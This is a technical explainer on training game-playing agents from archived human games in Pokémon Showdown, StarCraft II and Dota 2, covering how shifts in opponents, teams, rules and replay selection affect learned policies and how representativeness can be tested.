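# Training game-playing agents on old human games: how past play differs from today's players, and how to test whether the data are representative

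## How a policy learns from old games, and what it assumes about its opponents

A game-playing agent is a computer program that chooses moves in a game such as Go, StarCraft II or Pokémon. One common way to build an agent is to train it on games that people have already played. Websites and game servers store these games in large numbers, sometimes over a decade or more, and the stored record is the agent's *log*. The trained agent then plays against the *current population*, the people and programs who play the game now. They may use different characters, units or strategies from the players in the log, or play under rules that the publisher has changed since. As a result, training can prepare an agent well for opponents it will now rarely meet.

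A log is *representative* if its opponents, teams and rules occur about as often as in the current population, or if reweighting the logged games can make the frequencies match. How much an unrepresentative log harms a policy depends on what the policy learns from it.

### From a log to a policy

Training turns the log into a *policy*, a rule that takes what the agent has seen so far in a game and gives a probability for each action it could take next. Here the rule is a neural network. Seen from one player's side, a logged game is a sequence of situations, actions and rewards. The simplest reward is 1 at the end for a win and 0 for a loss. The sum of the rewards over a game is the *return*, so with this reward the average return is just the win rate. (Most systems also multiply later rewards by powers of a discount factor slightly below 1, which makes an early win worth a little more than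 a late one.)

*Imitation learning* trains the network to predict what the human did in each logged situation. Its basic form doesn't use the game's result. *Offline reinforcement learning* instead trains the network to maximize the return. *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial by Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), defines it as finding the best possible policy from a fixed set of recorded play, with no new games during training.

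Suppose that in some situation half of the logged players attacked and won 60% of those games, while the other half retreated and won 45%. An imitator learns to attack half the time, while an offline reinforcement learner shifts towards attacking. Many methods fall in between, and *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) arranges them on a line from exact copying to full reinforcement learning. Whichever method is used, the 60% and 45% are win rates against the opponents of the time. If today's players have learned to punish the attack, the logged games won't reflect that.

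### The opponent as part of the environment

Reinforcement learning theory mostly describes one agent in an environment. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the environment moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$, and the theory assumes that these probabilities stay fixed. In a two-player game, the next state depends on what both players do. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) explains that single-agent methods therefore suffice only while the opponents' strategies stay fixed.

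The standard way back to a single-agent problem is to fix the opponents' behaviour and average over it. Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, write the result in essentially this form:

$$P^{\sigma}(s' \mid s,a)=\sum_{a_o}\sigma(a_o \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,a,a_o)$$

Here $a_o$ is the opponent's action and $\sigma(a_o \mid s)$ is the probability that opponents choose it in state $s$. The rules of the game determine the $P$ on the right. The learner faces the $P^{\sigma}$ on the left, which also depends on how the opponents play.

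Suppose an attack in a Pokémon battle knocks out the opposing Pokémon if it stays in, but does almost nothing if the opponent switches to a resistant teammate. If 70% of the opponents in the log stay in but only 30% of today's opponents do, the probability of a knockout falls from 0.7 to 0.3. The policy's expected return changes even though the rules and the policy are the same. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) treats this dependence on other players' behavior as the basic difference between learning alone and learning among others.

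In games where players bring their own teams, new opponents also change the starting positions, because the first state of the game includes both teams, even if the agent cannot see all of the opponent's team.

Garrido-Merchán (2026) explains in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that treating other players as part of the environment is correct when their strategies are fixed, but incorrect when everyone is learning at once. A log of old games meets this condition because the players in it can no longer change. Training on the log is therefore a well-posed single-agent problem, and the learner may solve it very well. The error arises at deployment, when the opponents are different people.

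### The training objective and the make-up of a log

With opponents inside the environment, the training objective has to specify which opponents. Grigsby, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers*, the paper behind the agent Metamon, look for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{\pi_o,\,c_o,\,c_p} p(\pi_o,c_o)\;q(c_p)\;G(\pi;\,\pi_o,c_o,c_p)$$

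Here $G$ is the agent's return in games between two given sides, averaged over luck, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. The sum runs over the opponent's strategy $\pi_o$, the opponent's team $c_o$ and the agent's own team $c_p$. $p$ is the probability of meeting each opponent, and $q$ is the probability of the agent bringing each team. The opponent's strategy and team share one joint distribution because they are correlated. For example, few people who bring a slow defensive team play recklessly.

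The distribution $p(\pi_o,c_o)$ should describe the current population. Training uses the frequencies in the log instead, which amounts to assuming that teams and playstyles have never changed. Grigsby and colleagues themselves call this assumption false.

A log that spans years is a mixture of many past populations. Let $g$ stand for a complete game, with its rules, both teams, all the moves and the result. Let $N_y$ be the number of games people played in year $y$, $p_y(g)$ the probability that a game from that year is $g$, and $k_y(g)$ the chance that such a game reached the log. Then

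$$p_{\text{log}}(g)=\frac{\sum_y N_y\,k_y(g)\,p_y(g)}{\sum_y N_y\,\bar{k}_y}$$

where $\bar{k}_y$ is the average of $k_y(g)$ over that year's games. Each year counts in proportion to $N_y\bar{k}_y$, the number of its games that survive. A year with a million games, of which 2% survive, supplies 20,000 logged games. A year with 200,000 games, half of which survive, supplies 100,000. The quieter year gets five times the weight.

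The formula leaves room for four separate changes between the log and the present:

- The rules can change. A patch, meaning an update by the publisher, alters $P(s' \mid s,a,a_o)$ itself, so the same two actions in the same position lead somewhere else.
- The teams can change, and games then begin from different positions. Players call the mix of teams and strategies that is common at a given time the *metagame*.
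- The strategies can change while rules and teams stay as they were. Only $\sigma$ moves, as in the switching example.
- The selection of games can change or be lopsided. This concerns $k_y(g)$ alone, and the game and its players may be exactly the same as before.

People's choices about which games to save can distort results even within a single matchup. Suppose one kind of team beats another in 65% of games, but people save upsets twice as often as expected results. The log will then contain 70 losses by the stronger team for every 65 wins, which makes its logged win rate 48%. Adjusting the log's mix of teams to match today's would not correct this error.

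### Wrong frequencies and missing styles

Suppose a policy wins 65% of its games against opponents of style A and 40% against opponents of style B. If the opponents in the log are 70% A and 30% B, its expected win rate is 0.7 × 65% + 0.3 × 40% = 57.5%. If today's players are 40% A and 60% B, its expected win rate against them is 0.4 × 65% + 0.6 × 40% = 50%. The policy's win rate against each style is unchanged, so the drop comes entirely from facing style B twice as often.

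Reweighting corrects this by giving each logged game a weight equal to its style's share today divided by its share in the log, which is 40/70 ≈ 0.57 for A and 60/30 = 2 for B. The weighted average is 50%, and computing it requires no new games. In *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) prove that such weights recover a classifier's true average error whenever the training data include every kind of case that occurs in the test. The same identity, long known in statistics, applies to win rates. The method assumes that A players now play as A players did then. It also becomes less reliable when a few logged games carry most of the weight, because this reduces the effective sample size, as *Mandoline* (2021) notes. The same weights can be used in training, where they may produce a policy that does better against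 B but somewhat worse against A.

The mix of styles in the log also affects play within a game, because the agent cannot see which style it is facing. Bighashdel and colleagues point out that, for a player who remembers the whole game, an unknown member of a mixture is equivalent to a single opponent whose behaviour depends on the history. To predict that behaviour, the agent has to guess who the opponent is, and its guess starts from the mix in the log. Suppose B players make a certain opening move three times as often as A players. After seeing that move, an agent that started with the log's 30% chance of B should raise it to 56%, while one that started with today's 60% should raise it to 82%. After a second, independent clue of equal strength, the figures are 79% and 93%. Wrong frequencies therefore probably harm play most early in a game, before the opponent's moves have outweighed the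 starting guess.

If today's opponents are 30% A, 50% B and 20% a style C that never appears in the log, games against A and B contribute 19.5 and 20 percentage points to the policy's overall win rate. The win rate against C is unknown, so those games could add anywhere from 0 to 20 points, and the total lies between 39.5% and 59.5%. The weight for C would be 20% divided by zero, which is undefined. Rescaling the A and B games to fill the gap gives 49.4%, but this assumes the policy does as well against C as it does on average against A and B. The log has no games that could test that assumption. If C's share is also unknown, even the range can't be calculated.

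C violates *coverage*, the requirement that whatever occurs in deployment also occurs in the log, however rarely. Fang and colleagues prove that without coverage the reweighted error is always lower than the true error, because it leaves out the missing cases. Reweighting can still work without coverage. In a toy experiment, they trained a classifier on points from two squares of a two-by-two grid and tested it on all four. Reweighting did well under one arrangement of the labels and failed completely under another.

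Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, construct two versions of a two-by-two game that provably cannot be distinguished using the data. The row player wants a high number and the column player a low one. The log contains plenty of games for three of the four cells and none for the fourth, which is 0 in one version and 1 in the other.

| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ |
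|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| $a_2$ | 0 or 1 (never logged) | 0.75 |

The equilibrium (the pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone) is $a_1$ and $b_1$ if the missing entry is 0, and $a_2$ and $b_2$ if it is 1. Both versions of the game fit the log perfectly. Whatever strategies an algorithm returns, the two players' possible gains from switching add up to 0.25 or more in at least one version, and a bigger log of the same kind does not change this.

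Cui and Du conclude that finding an equilibrium requires a log in which each side's equilibrium strategy is played against every possible reply. Doing well against one fixed population is a single-agent problem, so the log need only cover what a best policy would encounter against that population.

How much of today's play is missing from a log also depends on how finely one sorts the games. Pokémon players choose from billions of possible teams, so many of today's exact teams will be absent from any log, even if every Pokémon on them appears in it. A network may apply what it learned about the parts of old teams to new ones, but one cannot tell from the log alone whether it does.

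### When the policy itself leaves the data

In papers on offline reinforcement learning, *distribution shift* usually means the difference between the learned policy's play and the logged play, rather than between past and present players. To do better than the players in the log, a policy must sometimes act differently from them, and the log then has little or no data on what happens next. Levine and colleagues describe questions about these outcomes as "what if" questions. Errors compound, because one wrong move leads to an unfamiliar position where the next move is more likely to be wrong too. Even if every logged action is optimal, a policy that imitates them and errs with probability $\epsilon$ per move on familiar positions can make on the order of $H^2\epsilon$ mistakes in a game of $H$ moves. If it could collect corrections in its own games, the figure would be on the order of $H\epsilon$.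 For a 1% error rate and 100 moves, that is 100 mistakes in the worst case without corrections and about one with them.

All of this can happen without a change of opponents. Bighashdel and colleagues collect games against the same opponents the learner has to beat, and the fixed dataset may still lack the positions that matter for beating them. Conversely, a policy that exactly imitates the logged players takes no action missing from the log, but a change of opponents can still hurt it. If its win rates against the two styles are the 65% and 40% above, its overall win rate drops from 57.5% to 50% when the mix of styles changes.

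An inequality that Kong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Composite Flow Matching for Reinforcement Learning with Shifted-Dynamics Data*, take from earlier work puts both problems on one line. In simplified notation:

$$\eta_{\text{now}}(\pi)-\eta_{\text{log}}(\pi)\;\ge\;-2C\,\mathbb{E}\big[D(\pi,\pi_{\text{log}})\big]\;-\;C\,\mathbb{E}\big[D(P_{\text{now}},P_{\text{log}})\big]$$

The left side is the policy's expected return in today's environment minus its expected return in the environment of the log. $D$ is a distance between probability distributions that runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The first term on the right measures how far the policy departs from the logged players, and it is zero for an exact imitator. The second term measures how far the transition probabilities have moved, which includes changes in opponents. It also covers changes in teams if one adds a dummy opening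 state whose only transition assigns the teams, a device Cui and Du mention for random starting positions.

The inequality is useful for separating the two sources of loss, but it is useless as a forecast for long games. With rewards of at most 1 and $\gamma=0.999$, the discount Grigsby and colleagues use in most of their tests, $C$ is two million, while two returns can never differ by more than 2,000.

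The two terms need different remedies. According to *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the dominant remedy in the field is conservatism, which means treating actions outside the data pessimistically and staying close to what people did. This shrinks the first term but doesn't change the second. It can even hurt, because the logged players' habits suited the opponents they had. *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2026), which studies learners that combine old data with new play, also treats environment change and coverage as separate quantities, and finds that the usefulness of old data depends on how they interact. They interact readily in a game, because an unfamiliar opponent steers play into positions missing from the log, where the policy's own moves are also untested.

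## Pokémon Showdown: ten years of replays and the players of 2025

Metamon learned from games on Pokémon Showdown, a website where thousands of people a day fight Pokémon battles. Each player brings a team of six Pokémon, each with up to four moves and, in most versions of the game, an ability and an optional item. One Pokémon per side is on the field at a time. On every turn, both players simultaneously choose either to use one of that Pokémon's moves or to switch to one of its five teammates, so each player has up to nine possible actions. A player whose whole team has fainted loses.

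Showdown reproduces the battle rules of each generation of the commercial games and divides each generation into tiers, each with its own list of permitted Pokémon. Grigsby and colleagues trained on 16 rulesets, four tiers in each of the first four generations, and tested mainly in OverUsed (OU), the most popular competitive tier. They chose the old generations because these hide the most information. Players learn about the opposing team only as its Pokémon enter the field and act, whereas from the fifth generation on, Showdown lets them see each other's teams before the battle.

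### Rebuilding a player's view

Showdown records each battle turn by turn in a replay, which it soon deletes unless somebody saves it. Grigsby and colleagues collected surviving replays from 2014 to September 2024 and reconstructed about 475,000 battles from them.

A replay contains what a spectator saw, and a spectator starts out knowing neither team. The policy has to choose moves as a player, who knows one team completely. The researchers therefore rebuilt each battle twice, once from each side, which gave about 950,000 sequences with 38 million decision points. They did this in four steps:

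1. Simulate the battle from the spectator's side, noting every Pokémon, move, item and ability as it comes to light.
2. Infer whatever was still hidden at the end, using statistics on how often people use each Pokémon and each set of moves.
3. Backfill the completed team into the earlier turns, so that the player "knows" it from the start.
4. Convert the result into the format that the agent sees when it plays live, with an action and a reward for each turn.

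One of their examples is a fourth-generation battle from July 2018. The player led with Piloswine and knocked out the opponent's Electrode with the move Earthquake on the first turn. Three of the player's six Pokémon looked like this at the end:

| Pokémon | What the replay revealed | What the reconstruction added |
|---|---|---|
| Piloswine | Life Orb (item), Oblivious (ability), Earthquake | Avalanche, Stealth Rock, Stone Edge |
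| Magneton | Leftovers (item), Substitute, Flash Cannon, Thunderbolt | Magnet Pull (ability), Explosion |
| Jynx | only that it was on the team | Focus Sash (item), Forewarn (ability), Focus Blast, Grass Knot, Lovely Kiss, Nasty Plot |

After backfilling, all of this appears in the player's view before the first move. The opponent's side stays as the spectator saw it, so Electrode's item and ability are marked as unknown. The guesses change only the record of the player's own team, and the opponent's logged moves still come from their real team.

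A wrong guess can still teach the policy something false. In the rebuilt record, the player could have used Stealth Rock, which damages opposing Pokémon as they enter the field, but chose Earthquake. If the real Piloswine carried a different move instead of Stealth Rock, the player never made that choice. Grigsby and colleagues acknowledge that an expert may have picked an action only because the alternatives in the dataset weren't actually available.

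They also discarded battles in which the spectator's record was ambiguous. More data of the same kind would not fill the resulting gaps, although they consider such situations rare. In the project's GitHub repository, UT-Austin-RPL's *Metamon*, the team now recommends training the agent first on replays and then on games it has played on a real server.

### Old trends in the data

Players change the teams they bring, even though the battle mechanics of the early generations are essentially fixed. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026), the report on a Pokémon AI competition, describes a metagame that shifts continuously as players develop new strategies and the community's governing body rebalances the tiers. Metamon's log combines battles from all the years.

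This matters because Metamon's policies receive information about only the opposing Pokémon currently on the field. They have to remember the others and guess at what hasn't been revealed yet. PokéAgent's *An Intro to Pokémon AI for Researchers* calls such guesses a major advantage but notes that they require detailed knowledge of "current team design trends". A policy trained on ten years of replays has learned something closer to the average of the trends over that period.

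Foul Play, which won the newest-generation tournament of that competition, would be easier to update than Metamon. It searches through possible continuations and keeps an explicit collection of likely movesets, drawn from usage statistics, forums and replays, so its maintainer can replace old statistics with new ones. What Metamon has learned about opponents is spread through the weights of a neural network, so changing it generally requires more training.

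Pooling also affects the reconstruction. In the first version of their paper, Grigsby and colleagues say they filled in hidden teams using all available historical statistics and ignored changes in team-building trends. Suppose that 80% of the teams with a certain Pokémon gave it a particular move in 2015, but only 20% did in 2024, and that the pooled figure is 50%. Suppose also that players reveal the move in half of the games where they have it. In the 2015 replays, 40% of teams reveal the move, and filling in the other 60% at the pooled rate adds 30 points, for a total of 70%. In the 2024 replays, 10% reveal it and filling in the rest adds 45 points, for a total of 55%, so the reconstructed teams show a drop of 15 points instead of the real 60.

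So the reconstruction can make old teams look too modern and new teams too old, and a comparison of the completed teams can miss the change. The revealed moves alone, at 40% and 10%, would still show the fourfold decline if players revealed the move equally often in both years.

In April 2025 the team replaced its original team predictor with one built on teams revealed in other replays. Metamon's page for its reconstructed replays on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, lists the older "NaiveTeamPredictor" for the dataset behind the paper. The published version of the paper by Grigsby and colleagues mentions the revealed teams of similar replays, but its experiments still use the original data. The newer statistics count how many replays "may have" used a given set of moves, meaning nothing in the battle ruled it out. This count also has a weakness, because a Pokémon that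 revealed nothing is compatible with every set.

### Which battles survived

Until the team began capturing battles itself, the log contained only replays that someone had saved. Players save replays to study them, to share a funny or surprising result, or to document a tournament match. Saved replays are therefore not a random sample of games on the *ladder*, the public ranked queue that matches players of similar rating, where Metamon would be tested. As the previous section showed, a preference for saving upsets can distort win rates even when the mix of Pokémon teams is right.

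Metamon also has a low volume of raw replays from 2021 to 2024, the years just before the paper's cutoff. The team attributes this to a suspected database failure at Showdown. The site recovered ladder replays from the outage but made them private by default, so most of the replays researchers can still find from that period come from tournaments. These years should be among the most informative about the players of early 2025, but the available replays are mostly from people playing under different incentives. Tournament players often know whom they will face and can choose a team for that opponent, which nobody can do in an anonymous queue.

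Later, the team started downloading battles in the 15 minutes before Showdown deletes them, whether or not a player had saved them. This removes much of the selection but makes the merged log inconsistent over time. The original 475,000 battles average fewer than 4,000 a month. For the paper's last model, the researchers added 50,000 battles from January to March 2025, or nearly 17,000 a month. The raw dataset then gained only 7,700 battles in the five weeks to late May. Comparing 2019 with early 2025 in this log would probably show more ordinary games in 2025 even if nobody had changed how they played.

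The change in collection cannot explain the results of the policies trained on replays alone, because their data stop in September 2024.

### Weak players, guessed actions and the agents' own games

The log includes players of all levels. Offline reinforcement learning can give little weight to weak players' losing moves, but those players also appear in the log as opponents. A risky attack may have a good record because many opponents failed to punish it, and the learner will then overestimate how well it works against stronger opponents. This error does more harm as the policy's rating rises, because the ladder matches it with stronger players.

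Ratings only roughly separate casual players from experienced ones. According to Grigsby and colleagues, the old generations have few casual players, and many low-rated usernames are alternate accounts of experienced players. The file names in the reconstructed dataset include each battle's date and rating, so users can still filter by both.

Some teams have responded by using less human data. PA-Agent won the first-generation tournament described by Karten and colleagues. Its developers started with only human games and reduced these to 10% of the data over six rounds of training, to keep out poor decisions. This also removes most of the evidence about how people play, so what the policy learns about its opponents depends more on the games between agents that replace the human ones.

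Some of the actions in the log are guesses. When a sleeping or paralysed Pokémon fails to act, spectators never learn which move its player chose. Grigsby and colleagues filled these gaps with the predictions of a small imitation network trained on an early version of the dataset. They later suspected that the guesses were poor, replaced them with those of a more accurate network, and retrained two 15-million-parameter policies. The imitation policy improved considerably, moving from the bottom of the ranking against scripted opponents to a place between a 200-million-parameter imitator and the reinforcement learners. The reinforcement learning policy showed no clear change, presumably because its training could already discount bad actions. These guesses would make the log differ from human play even if teams and styles had stayed the same for ten years.

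Finally, some of the agents' own games entered the data. From late December 2024, Metamon's policies played on the public ladder under ordinary usernames, while the download program collected battles there. The 50,000 battles added for the last model include many of these games. The paper's win-loss records show that the six learned policies that played before the last one had about 2,650 games between them. As a rough upper estimate, if all of these were collected, they made up around 5% of the new battles and 0.5% of all the human replays. The overall effect in early 2025 was probably small. It could be larger among highly rated games, where there are few players and a busy agent plays a larger share of the matches. It could also grow as more people run agents. By May 2026, one of Metamon's systems had reached first place on the human ladder in first-generation OU.

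### The case for "close enough"

Grigsby and colleagues call the assumption of unchanging teams and playstyles false, but add that it "may be close enough", particularly in early-generation OU. They note that these games are more than 15 years old and that most people who still play them competitively are dedicated specialists. They also describe team design as converging to an equilibrium, with perhaps many thousands of meaningfully different teams that are good enough to compete. After so much optimization, change should be slow.

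This argument is plausible, but it is stronger for which teams are good than for how often players use them. If fast teams beat defensive ones, defensive teams beat balanced ones, and balanced teams beat fast ones, players can keep rotating between the three without discovering anything new. A policy that guesses hidden information from old frequencies would then start from the wrong odds.

The argument applies less well outside the old OU tiers. The other tiers in the dataset have fewer replays and probably less settled play. Later versions of Metamon also play the OU tier of generation 9, a much newer game. When the team added that tier in June 2025, it had 1.2 million replays, more than twice as many as all the older rulesets combined. The published paper even presents the dataset's long time span as a way to study learning from strategies that change.

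"Close enough" is an informed guess by people who know the game well, but someone could test it for at least one old ruleset. *Your one-stop shop for GSC OU statistics*, a thread on the forum of Smogon, the main competitive Pokémon community, offers a database of 19,194 second-generation OU replays from January 2015 to April 2026. Comparing successive years would show how much the frequency of each team changed, though saved replays have selection problems too.

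### How the replay-only policies did against people

From late December 2024 to late March 2025, Grigsby and colleagues entered their policies in ranked battles against people. Each policy played for four to eight days, switching often between generations to face a wider range of opponents. The policies mostly used expert-designed sample teams from forums rather than teams drawn from the log.

The main measure was *GXE*, Showdown's estimate of a player's chance of beating a randomly drawn opponent from the rated pool. The best policy trained only on replays, a 200-million-parameter offline reinforcement learner, scored between 41% and 58% depending on the generation, about the level of an intermediate player. Policies that also trained on games between agents reached 64% to 80%. The best humans score between 74% and 90%.

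The raw records of two replay-only policies, in wins and losses, were:

| Policy | Gen 1 | Gen 2 | Gen 3 | Gen 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, 15 million parameters | 54–66 | 20–63 | 25–50 | 41–59 |
| Offline reinforcement learning, 200 million parameters | 72–60 | 49–56 | 68–67 | 32–42 |

These win-loss records don't measure strength well, because the ladder matches better players with harder opponents. In generation 2 the larger policy lost more games than it won, yet Showdown estimated that it would beat a random opponent more than half the time.

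An outdated log could explain a middling score, but so could imperfect learning from good data or a misleading reconstruction. People could also recognize the policy's username in repeat matches and adapt to it. Isolating the effect of time would require knowing how the same policy would have done against players from an earlier year, for example 2018. If it would have scored 50% against them too, then changes in teams and styles did not lower its score overall.

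When the researchers watched the agents play, most of the play looked human, but the agents sometimes made nonsensical decisions in long battles, particularly against rare teams or uncommon strategies. Gaps in coverage would produce such mistakes, but the mistakes aren't specific evidence of change over time, because a team can be just as rare in 2025 as it was in 2015. Long battles are also difficult because errors compound and each move has a limited number of uses. The researchers left this number out of the agent's inputs because replays don't record it reliably, and their strongest policies noticeably lost battles in which the opponent stalled until the uses ran out.

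The same caution applies to illegal actions. Humans can't select illegal moves, so none appear in the log, and the researchers treated them as a sign that a policy had encountered situations outside its training data. The policies trained by reinforcement learning chose valid actions 97–99% of the time against scripted bots and 95–98% of the time against humans. At first sight, the lower figure against humans suggests that they led the policies into less familiar situations.

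But nearly all of the illegal actions came in runs, once the policy was already losing or had hit a limitation of its inputs, such as the missing move counts. Humans are better than the bots at putting a policy in lost positions, which alone could explain the difference. The bots were also unfamiliar opponents, since they follow fixed rules that few people in the log would have followed, and the main tests against them used deliberately unusual, computer-generated teams. If only distance from the log mattered, one might expect more illegal actions against the bots than against people.

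### Measuring the players of 2025

Measuring how far a log is from the current population requires data on that population, but Showdown displays ratings for only the top 500 usernames in each ruleset. To place their agents among all players, Grigsby and colleagues had to recover the remaining ratings from battles they had captured in February and March 2025. They found 14,022 active usernames in the first four generations. Of these, 5,095 had played first-generation OU, but only 2,661 had played enough for a valid GXE. The comparison therefore left out nearly half of the first-generation OU usernames, which were the least active ones.

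Top players have competitive reasons to open new accounts, so one expert may appear in the data under several usernames, some with low ratings.

A tournament made this problem much worse during the tests. For several weeks, a competition in first-generation OU required its participants, including many top players, to use new accounts. Suppose an agent with a true rating of 1750 meets an expert whose true rating is 1800 but whose new account shows 1500. Under the standard Elo formula, the agent should win 81% of such games. It will really win about 43%, and the system will count the unexpected losses against it. (Glicko-1, the system behind the paper's main figures, gives less weight to opponents whose ratings are uncertain, which softens the effect.)

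The strongest Metamon policy had settled at a first-generation GXE of 79.9% after more than 100 battles, while the researchers were avoiding the tournament. Once they stopped avoiding it, the policy's rating declined over the next 100 games, although the policy had not changed. UT-Austin-RPL now lists it at 77%. The tournament also affected the previous policy's rating, but not that of the policy trained on replays alone.

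This episode shows that an unchanged agent can appear to get worse because other people changed accounts. It also makes it harder to weight logged games by rating, since a sample of low-rated battles from those weeks would contain expert play. Karten and colleagues call ratings on the public ladder "noisy and non-stationary", and they set up a separate server for their competition where agents play one another. Agents that stay fixed during testing and meet often can get much more stable ratings, but these ratings no longer measure performance against the people who play now.

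### Recent teams, matched by date and rating

In May 2026 the Metamon team released two collections of teams that address several of these problems. The general collection, gl_05_26, starts from ladder replays of recent months. Where part of a team is hidden, the software predicts it from what UT-Austin-RPL call "time- and rating-appropriate usage stats", so a strong player's team from spring 2026 gets details that strong players were using around then, instead of an average over all years and levels. In the invented example above, the reconstruction would fill the gaps in the 2015 and 2024 teams from each year's own statistics, and most of the lost trend would reappear.

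Smogon publishes monthly usage statistics that provide the raw data for such matching, with separate versions for higher-rated play. The *pokebot* dataset copies these statistics for ninth-generation OU and has files for each month from January 2025 to July 2026 at rating cutoffs of 1500 and 1825.

The general collection has about 29,000 teams for first-generation OU, 10,000 for the second generation, 107,000 for the third, 48,000 for the fourth and 139,000 for the ninth. A smaller collection, hl_05_26, uses only higher-rated and tournament-server games and has between 2,000 and 43,000 teams per generation. It favours replays that revealed more of the real team, so less of each team has to be guessed. Teams built to win quickly could be underrepresented as a result, because short battles tend to reveal less than long ones.

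Both collections update the teams but not how people play them. An agent can practise against a team from May 2026, but if another agent controls that team, the opponent's decisions still come from the logs and practice games it learned from.

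## StarCraft II and Dota 2: when a patch changes the rules under the data

Unlike the old Pokémon generations, StarCraft II, Dota 2 and League of Legends keep getting rule changes through updates called *balance patches*, which are meant to keep any one unit, character or strategy from dominating. A change that makes a character stronger is a *buff*, and one that makes it weaker is a *nerf*.

### What a patch does to old games

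Dota 2 is a game for two teams of five. Each player controls one of more than 100 characters, called heroes, and each team tries to destroy the other's base. Zhang and Keegan (2022), in *Characterizing disruptions in online gaming behavior following software patches*, give examples of changes from the game's patch notes. Patch 6.86, from December 2015, cut the price of an item called Quelling Blade from 225 to 200 gold and moved a camp of monsters on the map. It also added a new hero and shortened the wait between uses of the hero Enchantress's ability Enchant from 15 seconds to 12 at the ability's highest level.

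The patch shortened Enchant's cooldown from 15 seconds to 12, so the old games contain no example of a player using it again after 12 seconds and no record of what happens next. A policy trained on them will probably keep waiting 15 seconds. It may also play as if it were safe from an opponent's second Enchant for three seconds longer than it now is. In the notation of the first section, the patch has changed $P(s' \mid s,a,a_o)$. Teams and strategies change too, as some players pick Enchantress more often and others pick heroes that do well against her.

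Reweighting the logged games doesn't correct for new rules. If a hero won 55% of her games before a nerf and wins 48% after it, her old games still show 55%, whatever weight they get.

### Filtering by version and rating in StarCraft II

The simplest response is to throw away games from other versions. Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaStar Unplugged*, did this when they built a benchmark for offline reinforcement learning from human games of StarCraft II. In this game two players gather resources, build armies and fight over a map, each commanding one of three alien races. The researchers started with all the replays that the publisher, Blizzard, had released and applied two filters:

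| Replays kept | Games left |
|---|---|
| All public replays | about 20 million |
| Versions 4.8.2 to 4.9.2 only | nearly 5 million |
| Players rated above 3500 only (the top 22%) | about 1.4 million |

About 7% of the games survived. Each supplied two training episodes, one from each player's side, for a total of 2.8 million.

Mathieu and colleagues filtered the games by version for technical reasons, not to match current play. The remaining games still span two balance patches and a change of maps. The researchers considered the rule differences small enough to ignore, but they note that the data include each game's version, so a network could take it as an input. They already did something similar with skill. During training, they gave the network the rating of the player it was imitating, and during tests they set this input to the highest value to get the best play. A version input could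 work the same way, but only for versions already in the data.

How much does a narrower log cost? Mathieu and colleagues measured this for ratings by training imitation policies on different subsets and playing them against "very_hard", one of the game's built-in scripted opponents:

| Main training data | Episodes | Final training data | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated above 3500 | 2,776,466 | none | 84% |
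| Rated above 6000 | 64,894 | none | 65% |
| Rated above 6000, wins only | 32,447 | none | 51% |
| Rated above 3500 | 2,776,466 | 21,836 wins by players above 6200 | 89% |

Training only on the best players made the policy much worse, but training on everyone and then briefly on the best players (*fine-tuning*) improved it. The size of the data probably explains much of this. The best players' 64,894 episodes are only 2.3% of the total. In a separate test, a policy trained on 10% of the episodes did nearly as well as one trained on all of them, but performance fell substantially with less. Matchmaking may also play a part, since top players mostly face other top players rather than opponents like the scripted bot.

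The same approach might work for old games, by training on the large, old log and then fine-tuning on games from the current version, but this experiment doesn't test that. Weak players' games still follow the right rules, while an agent trained on games from before a patch may learn things that are now false. Fine-tuning would have to overwrite those habits, and a few thousand recent games may not include every situation where they matter. The larger the patch, the stronger the case for discarding old games. The researchers also trained only one policy per setting, so small differences between win rates could be due to chance.

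### What a fixed set of opponents can measure

For the final evaluation, Mathieu and colleagues used seven fixed opponents: the very_hard bot and six reference agents they had trained. They summarized the results with an Elo rating, on a scale where the bot has 1000, and *robustness*, which is meant to show how an agent does against its most difficult opponent.

The reported robustness scores make sense only as an agent's lowest win rate against any reference opponent. The printed formula is one minus that rate, which would give an agent that always won a score of 0. But the reported scores rise from 3% for the bot to 100% for the final version of the original AlphaStar, a much stronger agent that had also learned from new games. The best offline agent scored 50%, so on this reading none of the seven opponents beat it more than half the time. Plain imitation scored 25%.

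Like the ratings from the Pokémon competition's separate server, these numbers compare agents well but don't measure how an agent would do on the current ladder. Six of the seven opponents learned from the same filtered log as the agents under test, and the seventh follows a script. If ladder players have since found a strong opening that nobody used in versions 4.8.2 to 4.9.2, it can't affect either score. The robustness figure is the worst case among these seven opponents only. Mathieu and colleagues present their protocol as a compromise and say that games against a wide panel of humans would perhaps be the most informative test, but also the hardest to run.

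### How players respond to patches

Zhang and Keegan measured how much Dota 2 players changed their hero picks around 11 patches between May 2013 and June 2016. They counted the picks in about 532 million matches, for each of the 30 days before and after a patch. They compared each day's counts with those from 30 days after the patch, when they expected players to have settled on new strategies. For this comparison they used cosine similarity, which is 1 when players picked heroes in the same proportions on both days.

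For the median patch, the day before the release differed from the settled state by 0.023. The largest difference was 0.185, for patch 6.87. These small differences can hide larger changes, because cosine similarity depends mostly on popular heroes and ignores how people play them. A rare hero could double in popularity and hardly change the similarity.

On the first day after four of the 11 patches, hero picks were further from the settled state than they had been the day before the patch. For patch 6.80, the difference rose from 0.020 to 0.187. In a survey of 449 players by the same researchers, 14.0% said they normally pick the hero they consider strongest in the current version, but 44.3% said they do so after a patch. So the newest games in a log have the right rules but may have a temporary mix of heroes. Fine-tuning on the first few days of a new version could fit the policy to a mix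 that will be gone in a month.

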